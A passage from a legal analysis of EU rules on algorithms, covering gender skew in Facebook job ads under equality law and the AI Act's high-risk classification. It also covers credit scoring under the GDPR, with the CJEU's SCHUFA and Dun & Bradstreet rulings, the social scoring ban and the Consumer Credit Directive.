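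None of these tests rules out an innocent explanation. More men than women are trained mechanics, so software that selected only for qualifications would also show the vacancy mostly to men. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried to exclude this explanation by comparing pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivery drivers for a pizza chain and for a grocery service. The Intercept (2021) reported that they found a skew on Facebook but no evidence of systematic gender bias on LinkedIn. Facebook replied that its system uses many signals to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. The LinkedIn result suggests that jobs can be advertised online without this skew.

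### How a click forecast sorts people by gender

The researchers could not see inside Facebook's software, so they could not say why it produced the skew. A likely explanation is the way advertising auctions work, as a simplified example can show.

Suppose a garage offers €1 for each click on its mechanic vacancy. The software predicts from past behaviour that 1.2 percent of men and 0.8 percent of women will click. Showing the vacancy to a man is worth 1.2 cents to the garage, and showing it to a woman 0.8 cents. If other advertisers bid 1 cent for each ad space, the garage wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Women never see the vacancy, although they would have supplied 40 percent of the clicks if it had been shown to equal numbers of men and women.

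The auction thus turns a modest difference in interest into a very large difference in who sees the job. In practice, some women do see the vacancy, because the software predicts clicks for individuals and the competing bids vary. The skew can arise even if the software has no data on gender. If people who read about cars click on mechanic vacancies, and most of them are men, using that reading to predict clicks has nearly the same effect as using gender. The skew can also reinforce itself, because the software collects few clicks from people who rarely see the vacancy, and so has little chance to correct its forecast.

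Ad prices can cause a job advertisement to reach more men than women even when both are equally interested. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that the advertiser intended to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers compete for young women, which makes them more expensive to reach. Software that buys the cheapest views therefore shows the advertisement to more men.

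Neither route requires anyone at Meta or at the garage to want fewer female mechanics, so a rule against deliberately excluding women would not cover either one.

### What the Dutch and French equality bodies decided

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which judges complaints under Dutch equal treatment law, to examine Meta's advertising algorithm. Global Witness and a women's rights organisation also complained to the French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog. Both countries' data protection authorities received complaints too.

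The Dutch institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute reasoned that showing job advertisements to users is a service, so Meta itself must comply with the equal treatment law. It also found that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and did not.

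According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise it, and had not shown that it did so. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* also reports the institute's conclusion that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the software.

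The burden of proof decided the case. The complainants could show who had seen the advertisements, but only Meta had the data that could have explained how the algorithm chose those people.

The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) describes the Defender's finding that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender, which amounts to indirect discrimination. The Defender recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. In early November Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

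Meta's main defence in 2023 was that it restricts how advertisers target job, housing and credit campaigns and does not let them choose the audience's gender. This answers an older complaint, that in 2021 Facebook approved test advertisements that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Global Witness withdrew those advertisements before anyone saw them. The restrictions do not address the later tests, in which the advertiser chose no gender and Facebook's own software produced the skew.

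Neither equality body can fine Meta or force it to change the algorithm. The French deadline passed in early 2026, but neither side appears to have published an outcome. The two data protection authorities do not appear to have issued a decision either.

When the US Justice Department sued Meta over how its software distributed housing advertisements, Meta settled and agreed to develop a new system to reduce the disparities, under court oversight. Global Witness points out that the settlement covers only housing and only users in the United States. In the garage example, at 1 cent per view, a click from a man costs the garage 83 cents and a click from a woman €1.25, so under such a remedy either the garage or Meta has to pay more to reach a balanced audience.

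### The high-risk list and its exemption

Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that targeted advertisements are included because software that tailors an advertisement to certain groups determines who learns of a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply.

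Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into another format.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging errors in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
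- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or looking up the relevant legal provisions.

The provider judges whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and a market surveillance authority can overrule it. But under the last part of Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III cannot use the exemption if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so whether a listed system can avoid the heaviest duties depends on a concept from data protection law.

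According to the draft, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement. In the Commission's example, software that compares new hiring decisions with a company's past ones to find inconsistencies might qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

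Facebook's software uses a person's behaviour to predict whether they will click on a vacancy. This evaluates their interests and is therefore profiling, so the exemption does not apply. Under the draft, a system for targeting job advertisements is high-risk even without profiling if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or can lead to discrimination. Having a person approve each campaign does not avoid the high-risk classification, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

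The Commission excludes from the list advertisements that present a company as a good employer without mentioning a specific vacancy. It also excludes targeting based on objective and non-discriminatory requirements of the job, such as showing a vacancy for a surgeon only to qualified surgeons. The exclusion that matters most for online platforms covers advertisements placed only according to context, such as a nursing vacancy that anyone visiting a website for nurses can see.

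The draft exempts only ad placement that relies exclusively on context. Meta's "less personalised" ads, as introduced in 2024, would not qualify because they also used age and gender. A version of these ads that satisfies the consent rules of the GDPR and the DMA could therefore still be high-risk when it advertises a job.

### Connected systems count as one

An advertisement usually passes through several pieces of software. One finds possible viewers, another predicts clicks, a third sets the bid and a fourth spreads the budget over the day. Meta might argue that predicting clicks is only a preparatory task, or that setting the bid is a narrow procedural one.

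Under the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. If the combined system serves a purpose in Annex III, a part cannot rely on the exemption even if it would qualify alone. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards such a purpose. The provider can assess a component on its own only if it is separable and does not contribute to the result, such as a tool that converts the text of a vacancy into Facebook's format.

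This rule is easy to apply to Meta, which owns the whole sequence, but harder to apply to the open advertising auction, where a supply-side platform, an exchange and a demand-side platform may each own a part. If their software counts as one system, it must have a provider, but none of these companies developed or sold the whole system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities are divided between companies.

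The classification guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, according to the software company Secure Privacy, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

### Whether a general advertising tool falls in

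Meta built its software to show every kind of advertisement to the people most likely to respond, not to recruit workers, and most of those advertisements have nothing to do with jobs. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

The European Commission's draft treats high-risk purposes as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for many purposes and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system analyses browsing patterns and user characteristics to place job advertisements on social media.

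There are good arguments for a narrower reading. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider specifies, while Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers foreseeable uses the provider did not intend. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider such misuse, but does not make a system high-risk because of it. Guidelines can interpret the Act but not extend it. The broad reading could also put software that mostly advertises shoes and holidays under the full high-risk rules because a small share of its advertisements are for jobs. Meta could also argue that a job advertisement open to all adults in a country is not "targeted", whereas advertisers in the Commission's social media example supply criteria such as age or education.

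The last argument is the weakest, because the test in the draft is whether an algorithm tailors the audience, and Facebook's software does so automatically. The argument about intended purpose is stronger in general, but it works less well for Meta, which has special settings for employment campaigns and told Global Witness about them. Meta can hardly call job advertisements an unintended use when it has written rules for them. A demand-side platform that bars vacancies in its contracts, sales material and software would have a much better case.

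Meta could try to limit the consequences by building a separate delivery system for vacancies. If that system used the same click forecasts, the rule on connected systems would probably bring the forecasting software back into the high-risk category. A system that chose viewers at random from adults within commuting distance, or only by the content of the page, would probably fall outside point 4(a). Employers would pay more per click, but such a system would remove the cause of the skew.

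### Is the employer a deployer?

Meta is the provider of its advertising software and very probably also a deployer. The employer's role is less clear. It depends on whether buying an advertisement counts as using the system under one's own authority, and the Commission's draft does not address this.

The garage in the example logs in to Meta's advertising tool, chooses clicks as its goal, sets a country and a budget, and can stop the campaign at any time. It therefore appears to use the system under its own authority. The garage cannot see how the software works, but this matters little because most deployers cannot either, which is why the Act requires providers to give them instructions. In Casaburo's analysis of the advertising auction, an advertiser is a joint controller under the GDPR for similar reasons, since it starts the campaign and can end it.

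But the garage could reply that it bought advertising space, as it would in a newspaper, and that a newspaper's advertisers are not considered users of its printing press. Meta runs the software on its own servers, with its own users' data, and chooses who sees the ad. The garage cannot look at the forecasts, correct them or decide that a particular woman should see the vacancy, so duties of oversight would mean little for it.

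Whether an employer counts as a deployer may depend on how much it decides about the audience. An employer that uploads a list of its current staff and asks a platform to find similar people influences the audience far more than one that only names a country. If a recruitment agency runs the campaign, the agency is more likely to be the deployer.

Under Article 25, anyone, including an employer, who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the provider of an advertising tool consistently rules out job advertisements and the garage uses the tool for a vacancy anyway, the garage could become responsible for documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write.

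### The duties from December 2027 and their GDPR counterparts

If Meta's system is high-risk, the AI Act's duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. Most of them fall on Meta as provider, and most resemble something the GDPR already requires of Meta as controller.

| Duty under the AI Act | What Meta would have to do for job advertisements | Closest GDPR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify risks to fundamental rights, test the delivery and reduce the risks throughout the system's life | DPIA (Article 35) |
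| Data quality (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, look for bias and take measures against it | Accuracy and data minimisation (Article 5) |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Describe the system for the authorities and keep the description for ten years | Records of processing (Article 30) |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Make the system record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Accountability and storage limitation (Article 5) |
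| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell deployers how the system works and where it may fail | Information for the people profiled (Articles 13 and 14) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable trained people to understand, override and stop the system | Human review of solely automated decisions (Article 22) |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Keep the system reliable and protect it from attack | Security (Article 32) |
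| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the system against the requirements before use and sign a declaration | Voluntary certification only (Article 42) |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the system in an EU database | None; the records stay inside the company |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report breaches of fundamental rights law that the system causes | Notification of data breaches (Article 33) |

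The DPIA and the AI Act's risk management duty look similar but often protect against different things. In a DPIA, Meta assesses how its use of data could affect people. A good DPIA on job advertisements should already cover discrimination, so Meta could reuse much of it for risk management. But the AI Act requires more testing, and the work continues after the system goes live.

For job advertisements, the data quality duty is the most important and the hardest to fulfil. Meta's record of clicks can be complete and accurate and still reproduce a labour market in which few women repair cars. Representative data are therefore not enough, and Article 10 of the AI Act also requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This can conflict with data minimisation, because a developer may want more data on the few women who clicked on mechanic vacancies, while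 the GDPR limits it to the data it needs.

Logs raise a similar conflict. A useful log of a job campaign records who saw it, and Meta should delete that personal data when it no longer needs it. Without the logs, nobody could check afterwards whether women saw the vacancy. The AI Act normally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but data protection law prevails where the two conflict. Logs are especially valuable here because the people who are disadvantaged do not know it. Under the GDPR, a woman can ask Meta for the data it holds about her, but her own data will not show which vacancies her male neighbour saw.

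Human oversight could mean that employees monitor the share of women among a vacancy's viewers and can halt the campaign when it falls too low, since no one can approve each view of an advertisement. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights demanded something close to this under equal treatment law. Article 22 of the GDPR instead gives individuals the right to have a person review a decision about them, but it is uncertain whether failing to show someone a vacancy is a significant enough decision for this right to apply.

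For systems under point 4 of Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check Meta's work before the system goes into use. Following harmonised standards makes the assessment easier, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. Until the others are published, Meta would have to work out for itself how large a skew it may tolerate, because the Act sets no figure.

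A deployer's duties are lighter. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it sees a serious risk. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. An employer has no way to tell the people who never saw its vacancy, which is another reason to regard Meta as the deployer. An ordinary private employer does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires mainly for public services, lending and insurance.

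These obligations may apply to Meta later than December 2027, because a system already in use by then has to comply only after a significant change in its design. Recital 177 equates this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Routine retraining on new clicks might not qualify, but replacing the forecasting model probably would. Meta updates its advertising software often, so the exception may not protect it for long, but the company has a reason to dispute whether each update counts as a significant change.

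### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Meta cannot find out whether its software disadvantages a group unless it knows who belongs to that group. Gender and age are not special categories under Article 9 of the GDPR, so Meta needs only an ordinary legal basis to compare the men and women who saw a vacancy. Legitimate interests would be a plausible basis, because a check for discrimination is narrow, benefits users and is something they might reasonably expect.

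Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. This made it difficult to test for some of the most serious kinds of bias, because equality law prohibits employment discrimination on the same grounds. Article 4a of the AI Act now allows such tests and, unlike Article 10(5), which it replaced, is not limited to providers of high-risk systems.

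In November 2025, the Commission had proposed requiring only that the use of sensitive data be "necessary", and also proportionate for systems outside the high-risk category. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS accepted the wider scope in principle but asked the legislators to restore strict necessity, and to allow the use of sensitive data for other systems only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They were concerned that companies could use a vague permission to collect sensitive data about almost anyone, since almost any AI system can have some bias.

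Parliament and Council restored the stricter test. The two authorities had also opposed a plan to abolish registration for listed systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), because the exemption would become easier to claim without good reason. The Commission's draft guidelines, published after the legislators reached their compromise, still include the registration duty.

A company must first establish that other data would not suffice. It must then pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them afterwards. Article 4a provides the exception from the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR, but the company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

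Suppose Meta wants to know whether an advertisement for shop managers reaches people of Moroccan origin in the Netherlands. It may have no reliable record of its users' origins. It could estimate them from names and neighbourhoods, but the Court of Justice's reasoning in Meta's own case implies that an estimate of someone's ethnicity is sensitive data even when it is wrong. To test for fairness, Meta would be building the kind of profile that data protection law tries to prevent. A panel of volunteers who state their origin and give explicit consent would be less intrusive, and if it were large enough to reveal a skew, the estimates would no longer be strictly necessary. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a panel big enough to study gender may contain very few people from a small minority.

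## Credit scores in Germany and Austria: automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Automatically refusing someone a loan clearly counts as a decision about that person under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it is uncertain whether failing to show them a job advertisement does. The Court of Justice has interpreted the article in two disputes about credit scores, which predict how likely a person is to pay.

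The Court's reasoning covers any score that a company calculates from personal data, although neither dispute was about clicks or searches. A lender can calculate a score from browsing records as easily as from salaries.

### The ban in Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, holds that this provision applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and its effects are serious enough.

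The word "right" suggests that people have to object before the rule protects them. The Court read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A lender whose software refuses applicants without a valid exception breaks the law even if none of them complains. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
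- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain comparable safeguards. Even then, the decision may not use special categories of data, such as health or religion, unless the person explicitly consents to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The company must tell people that it makes such decisions and explain their logic and consequences. It also still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

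The contract exception, which seems made for lenders, applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Automation makes lending faster and cheaper, but that does not make it necessary. In Meta's case, the Court accepted a contract as a legal basis only for data use that the service could not work without. If it reads "necessary" as strictly here, a lender would have to show that it could not reasonably involve its staff in the decision. The proposed data omnibus would reword Article 22.

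### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks, shops and others with information on people's creditworthiness. To score a person, it assigns them to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. If 8 percent of the group failed to repay their loans, the person's estimated risk is about 8 percent, even if they are careful with money.

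A woman whom the Court of Justice calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision.

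On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and it had significant effects, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

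The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because the bank would have made the decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. A company could then avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. This makes its reach hard to predict. Suppose 1,000 people with a score below a bank's limit apply for a loan. If the bank refuses 980 of them, it draws strongly on the score. If its employees study each file and approve 400, it probably does not. The Court named no percentage, so national courts will have to judge the cases in between. Whether Article 22 covers a score therefore depends on how the agency's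 customers use it, and the same score could be an automated decision at one bank but not at another.

An agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions. The only German law that could authorise SCHUFA's scoring was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It requires, among other things, that the data be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and it forbids scores based only on addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Paragraph 31 was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or lacks a legal basis.

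If Paragraph 31 fails the test, SCHUFA would have to rely on explicit consent or a contract. It has no loan contract with the people it scores. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" controller, which may be the bank, but SCHUFA would then have to show that the bank could not lend without an automated score.

### What the company must explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU considered what this means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

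A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then refused to do so because it thought the agency had already told CK enough.

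What the agency had told her was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, although the assessment it had supplied to the phone operator had led to her refusal. The Vienna administrative court therefore suspected that the explanation was untrue, and appointed an expert to determine what CK needed in order to check it. The expert listed:

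- the data about her that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- the scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers

In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice did not adopt the list, but it held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached in their case. The company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

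Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. But a company must still explain its software, however complex it is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. This would be more useful to her than a page of coefficients, and the agency would not have to publish its model.

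CK also wanted to know whether the explanation was true. The Court said that people can check the accuracy of their data through the ordinary right of access, including the credit profile the agency created. It also said that the agency must explain any difference between the profile used against CK and the one she was shown.

Austrian law generally excluded the right of access where it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a member state may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This is an effective answer to the secrecy argument that both agencies had used, because the company no longer judges its own claim. But someone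 in CK's position must start a procedure, possibly over a €10 phone contract, and trust an official's decision about information she cannot see.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives its current wording. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision.

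Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. These systems cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), because they profile people. The European Commission's draft guidelines, however, limit point 5(b) to scores that affect access to financial resources or to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. They would exclude systems that the provider intends solely for premium credit cards or holiday loans, software that mainly detects fraud, and software that only sets interest rates after another system has assessed the borrower. Software that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate would be covered. CK's phone contract would count as an essential service, so a score for it would be high-risk, however small the monthly payment.

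The two rights differ most in who has to explain. Under the GDPR, the duty falls on the controller that produces the score, which in the SCHUFA case was SCHUFA itself. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, it falls on the deployer that takes the decision. The Commission's draft treats a credit agency that runs its own scoring system and sells the scores as the deployer. Read literally, Article 86 therefore does not cover the most common arrangement in consumer credit, where the agency deploys the system but the bank, which may not be a deployer, refuses the loan. The Court closed this gap in the GDPR and could do the same for Article 86 by treating the score as the agency's decision, but nobody can rely on that yet.

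Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere (Article 86(3)), and the right in Article 15(1)(h) is now a strong one. Researchers at AlgoSoc argue that Article 86 adds little meaningful protection to it, which is largely true of fully automated refusals. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the new right. The consumer organisation wants explanations under Article 86 to cover the system's purpose and the specific data it used, and to enable people to recognise violations of their rights.

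### Decisions that a person signs off

Article 86 matters more when an employee makes the final decision, because human involvement has different effects in the two laws.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a decision that a person really takes, so the right to contest the decision and the Court's reading of Article 15(1)(h) do not apply either. The person must do more than press a button. Under guidelines that the national data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. After the SCHUFA judgment, a bank clerk who nearly always follows the score does not exempt the credit agency from Article 22, because the score already counts as the decision.

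Under the AI Act, by contrast, a credit scoring system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output, just as a system for job advertisements does. In paragraph 70 of its draft, the European Commission applies this rule to every purpose in Annex III. The blog Data Protection Report (2026) likewise states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

Take three banks that use the same scoring software.

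| How the bank decides | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses applicants automatically | Applies | High-risk |
| A clerk signs each refusal and almost never departs from the score | Applies | High-risk |
| A loan officer examines each file and often departs from the score | Does not apply | High-risk |

Article 86 could make a difference to customers of the bank with the loan officer, because a machine's estimate influenced the outcome but they cannot use the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions. The AI Act's oversight duty may increase the number of such customers, because a bank that gives its staff real power to overrule the software, as the Act intends, also takes its decisions out of the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR.

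### Two assessments before the first score

A lender must analyse the risks before it scores anyone. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a company evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, which fairly describes credit scoring. The lender must describe how it uses the data, show that this use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and its measures against them.

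From 2 December 2027 it must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Most private companies don't have to. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of the systems in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. Point 5(c) concerns risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's draft, this includes private long-term care insurance and the life insurance that banks sell with mortgages, but not car or home insurance, or software that only handles claims. Point 5(c) has no equivalent to the fraud detection exception in point 5(b).

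In the FRIA the deployer describes:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the harm they could suffer
- how its staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The company then has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whereas the GDPR requires a company to notify an authority about a DPIA only if a high risk remains after it has taken measures to reduce it.

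Much of this will already be in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the deployer may reuse. The European Union has told the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, to develop a questionnaire that allows references to the DPIA.

A health insurer that wants to set premiums partly by postcode would ask in its DPIA whether it needs the postcode, how long it should keep it, and what could happen to customers if the estimate is wrong. For the FRIA, it would also have to consider how many people in poor districts would no longer be able to afford cover, and what it would do about that once the system is running. A thorough DPIA would touch on this too, because Article 35 refers to people's rights and freedoms in general. In practice, a company that treats the DPIA as a data security exercise will still have to write most of the FRIA.

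### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act prohibits some scores, however carefully they are assessed. The prohibition is already in force and binds companies as well as public authorities. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

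Several law firms have summarised examples from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* mentions a tax authority that uses unrelated data, such as taxpayers' social habits or internet connections, to help select returns for closer inspection. DAC Beachcroft cites an insurance company that collects people's spending and other financial information from a bank and uses it to refuse life insurance or charge higher premiums, although the data have no bearing on eligibility. Wiggin's list of banned practices includes assessing creditworthiness using variables with no apparent connection to that purpose.

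Ordinary credit scoring remains lawful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, as long as banks use relevant financial data, do not add data from unrelated social contexts, and do not treat people in an unjustified or disproportionate way.

The phrase "no apparent connection" is hard to interpret. Software that learns from past loans keeps a variable because it helps to predict who will repay, so a lender can always show a statistical connection. If that were enough, the ban would hardly ever apply to credit. The Commission's example makes more sense if the connection must be one a person can understand. Anyone can see why late payment of rent is relevant to future payments. The number of someone's friends who have moved house may predict defaults just as well, but no one could explain to the applicant why it should count against them.

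### What lenders may look at

The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires lenders to check whether consumers can repay before granting credit. It has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. It does not cover loans secured by a mortgage, and a phone contract like CK's is not normally a credit agreement because the customer pays for the service month by month.

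According to the European Parliament's summary of the rules, the assessment must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. This can include evidence of income, assets, debts and other commitments, but not special categories of data.

Lenders may obtain this information from the consumer, their own records or external sources, including credit databases. Article 18, in the text published by LawPlayer, excludes social networks from the external sources and requires lenders to verify the information they collect. Article 19 forbids lenders to use any special categories of data, or personal data from social networks, that a credit database contains, so a lender cannot get around the rule by having an agency collect the posts.

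According to the European Parliament's summary, the Directive also gives consumers rights whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. On request, the lender must explain the assessment and its logic clearly, listen to the consumer's view and have a person review the assessment and the decision. These rights are wider than those in Article 22 of the GDPR because the assessment need only involve automated processing, so they apply even if a loan officer examines every file. For consumer credit, they cover much of what Article 86 of the AI Act might otherwise have covered.

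One weakness is that the Directive binds the member states, which have to write it into national law. If a country is late, a borrower generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private lender.

### One refused application

Suppose a hospital nurse in Linz applies online for a €4,000 loan to replace his boiler. The lender uses software trained on data about earlier borrowers to score applicants out of 100, and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 60. The score is based on his income, his repayment history, when he visits websites that share data with the lender, and his contacts on a social network. He works nights, so he is often online at three in the morning, and several of his contacts have unpaid debts. The software gives him a score of 53, so the lender refuses the loan.

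| Input | His points | Consumer Credit Directive | GDPR | Social scoring ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 of 40 | Allowed; the lender must verify it | Allowed if accurate and necessary | Not affected |
| Repayment history | 22 of 30 | Allowed; credit databases record arrears | Allowed, but not for an unlimited time | Not affected |
| Browsing hours | 3 of 15 | Very hard to justify as financial information | Probably breaches purpose limitation and data minimisation | Probably banned |
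| Social-media contacts | 4 of 15 | Not allowed | May reveal religion or origin; also concerns the contacts' data | Very probably banned |

In another judgment of 7 December 2023, also about SCHUFA, the Court held that a private agency may not keep a record of a person's release from remaining debts after insolvency longer than the public insolvency register does. A lender that relies on older entries may be using data that should have been deleted.

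The browsing hours raise most of the legal questions because no rule mentions them. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender would have to argue that the time of day reveals something about the nurse's economic circumstances. Under the GDPR, it would need a legal basis for using data that other websites collected for other purposes, and his consent to the cookies involved. The social scoring ban very likely applies too, because his visits to a news site at night are unrelated to a loan but count against him when he applies for one. If the lender recorded only visits to its own application page, it could argue that the data arose in the context of the loan. The dispute would then be about whether refusing someone for applying at night is justified.

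The applicant's contacts are easier to assess, because the Directive excludes social networks as a source and his friends' debts are not his social behaviour. Asking for his consent would not solve the lender's problem, since consent lifts neither the ban in the AI Act nor the limits in the Directive, and he cannot consent on behalf of his friends.

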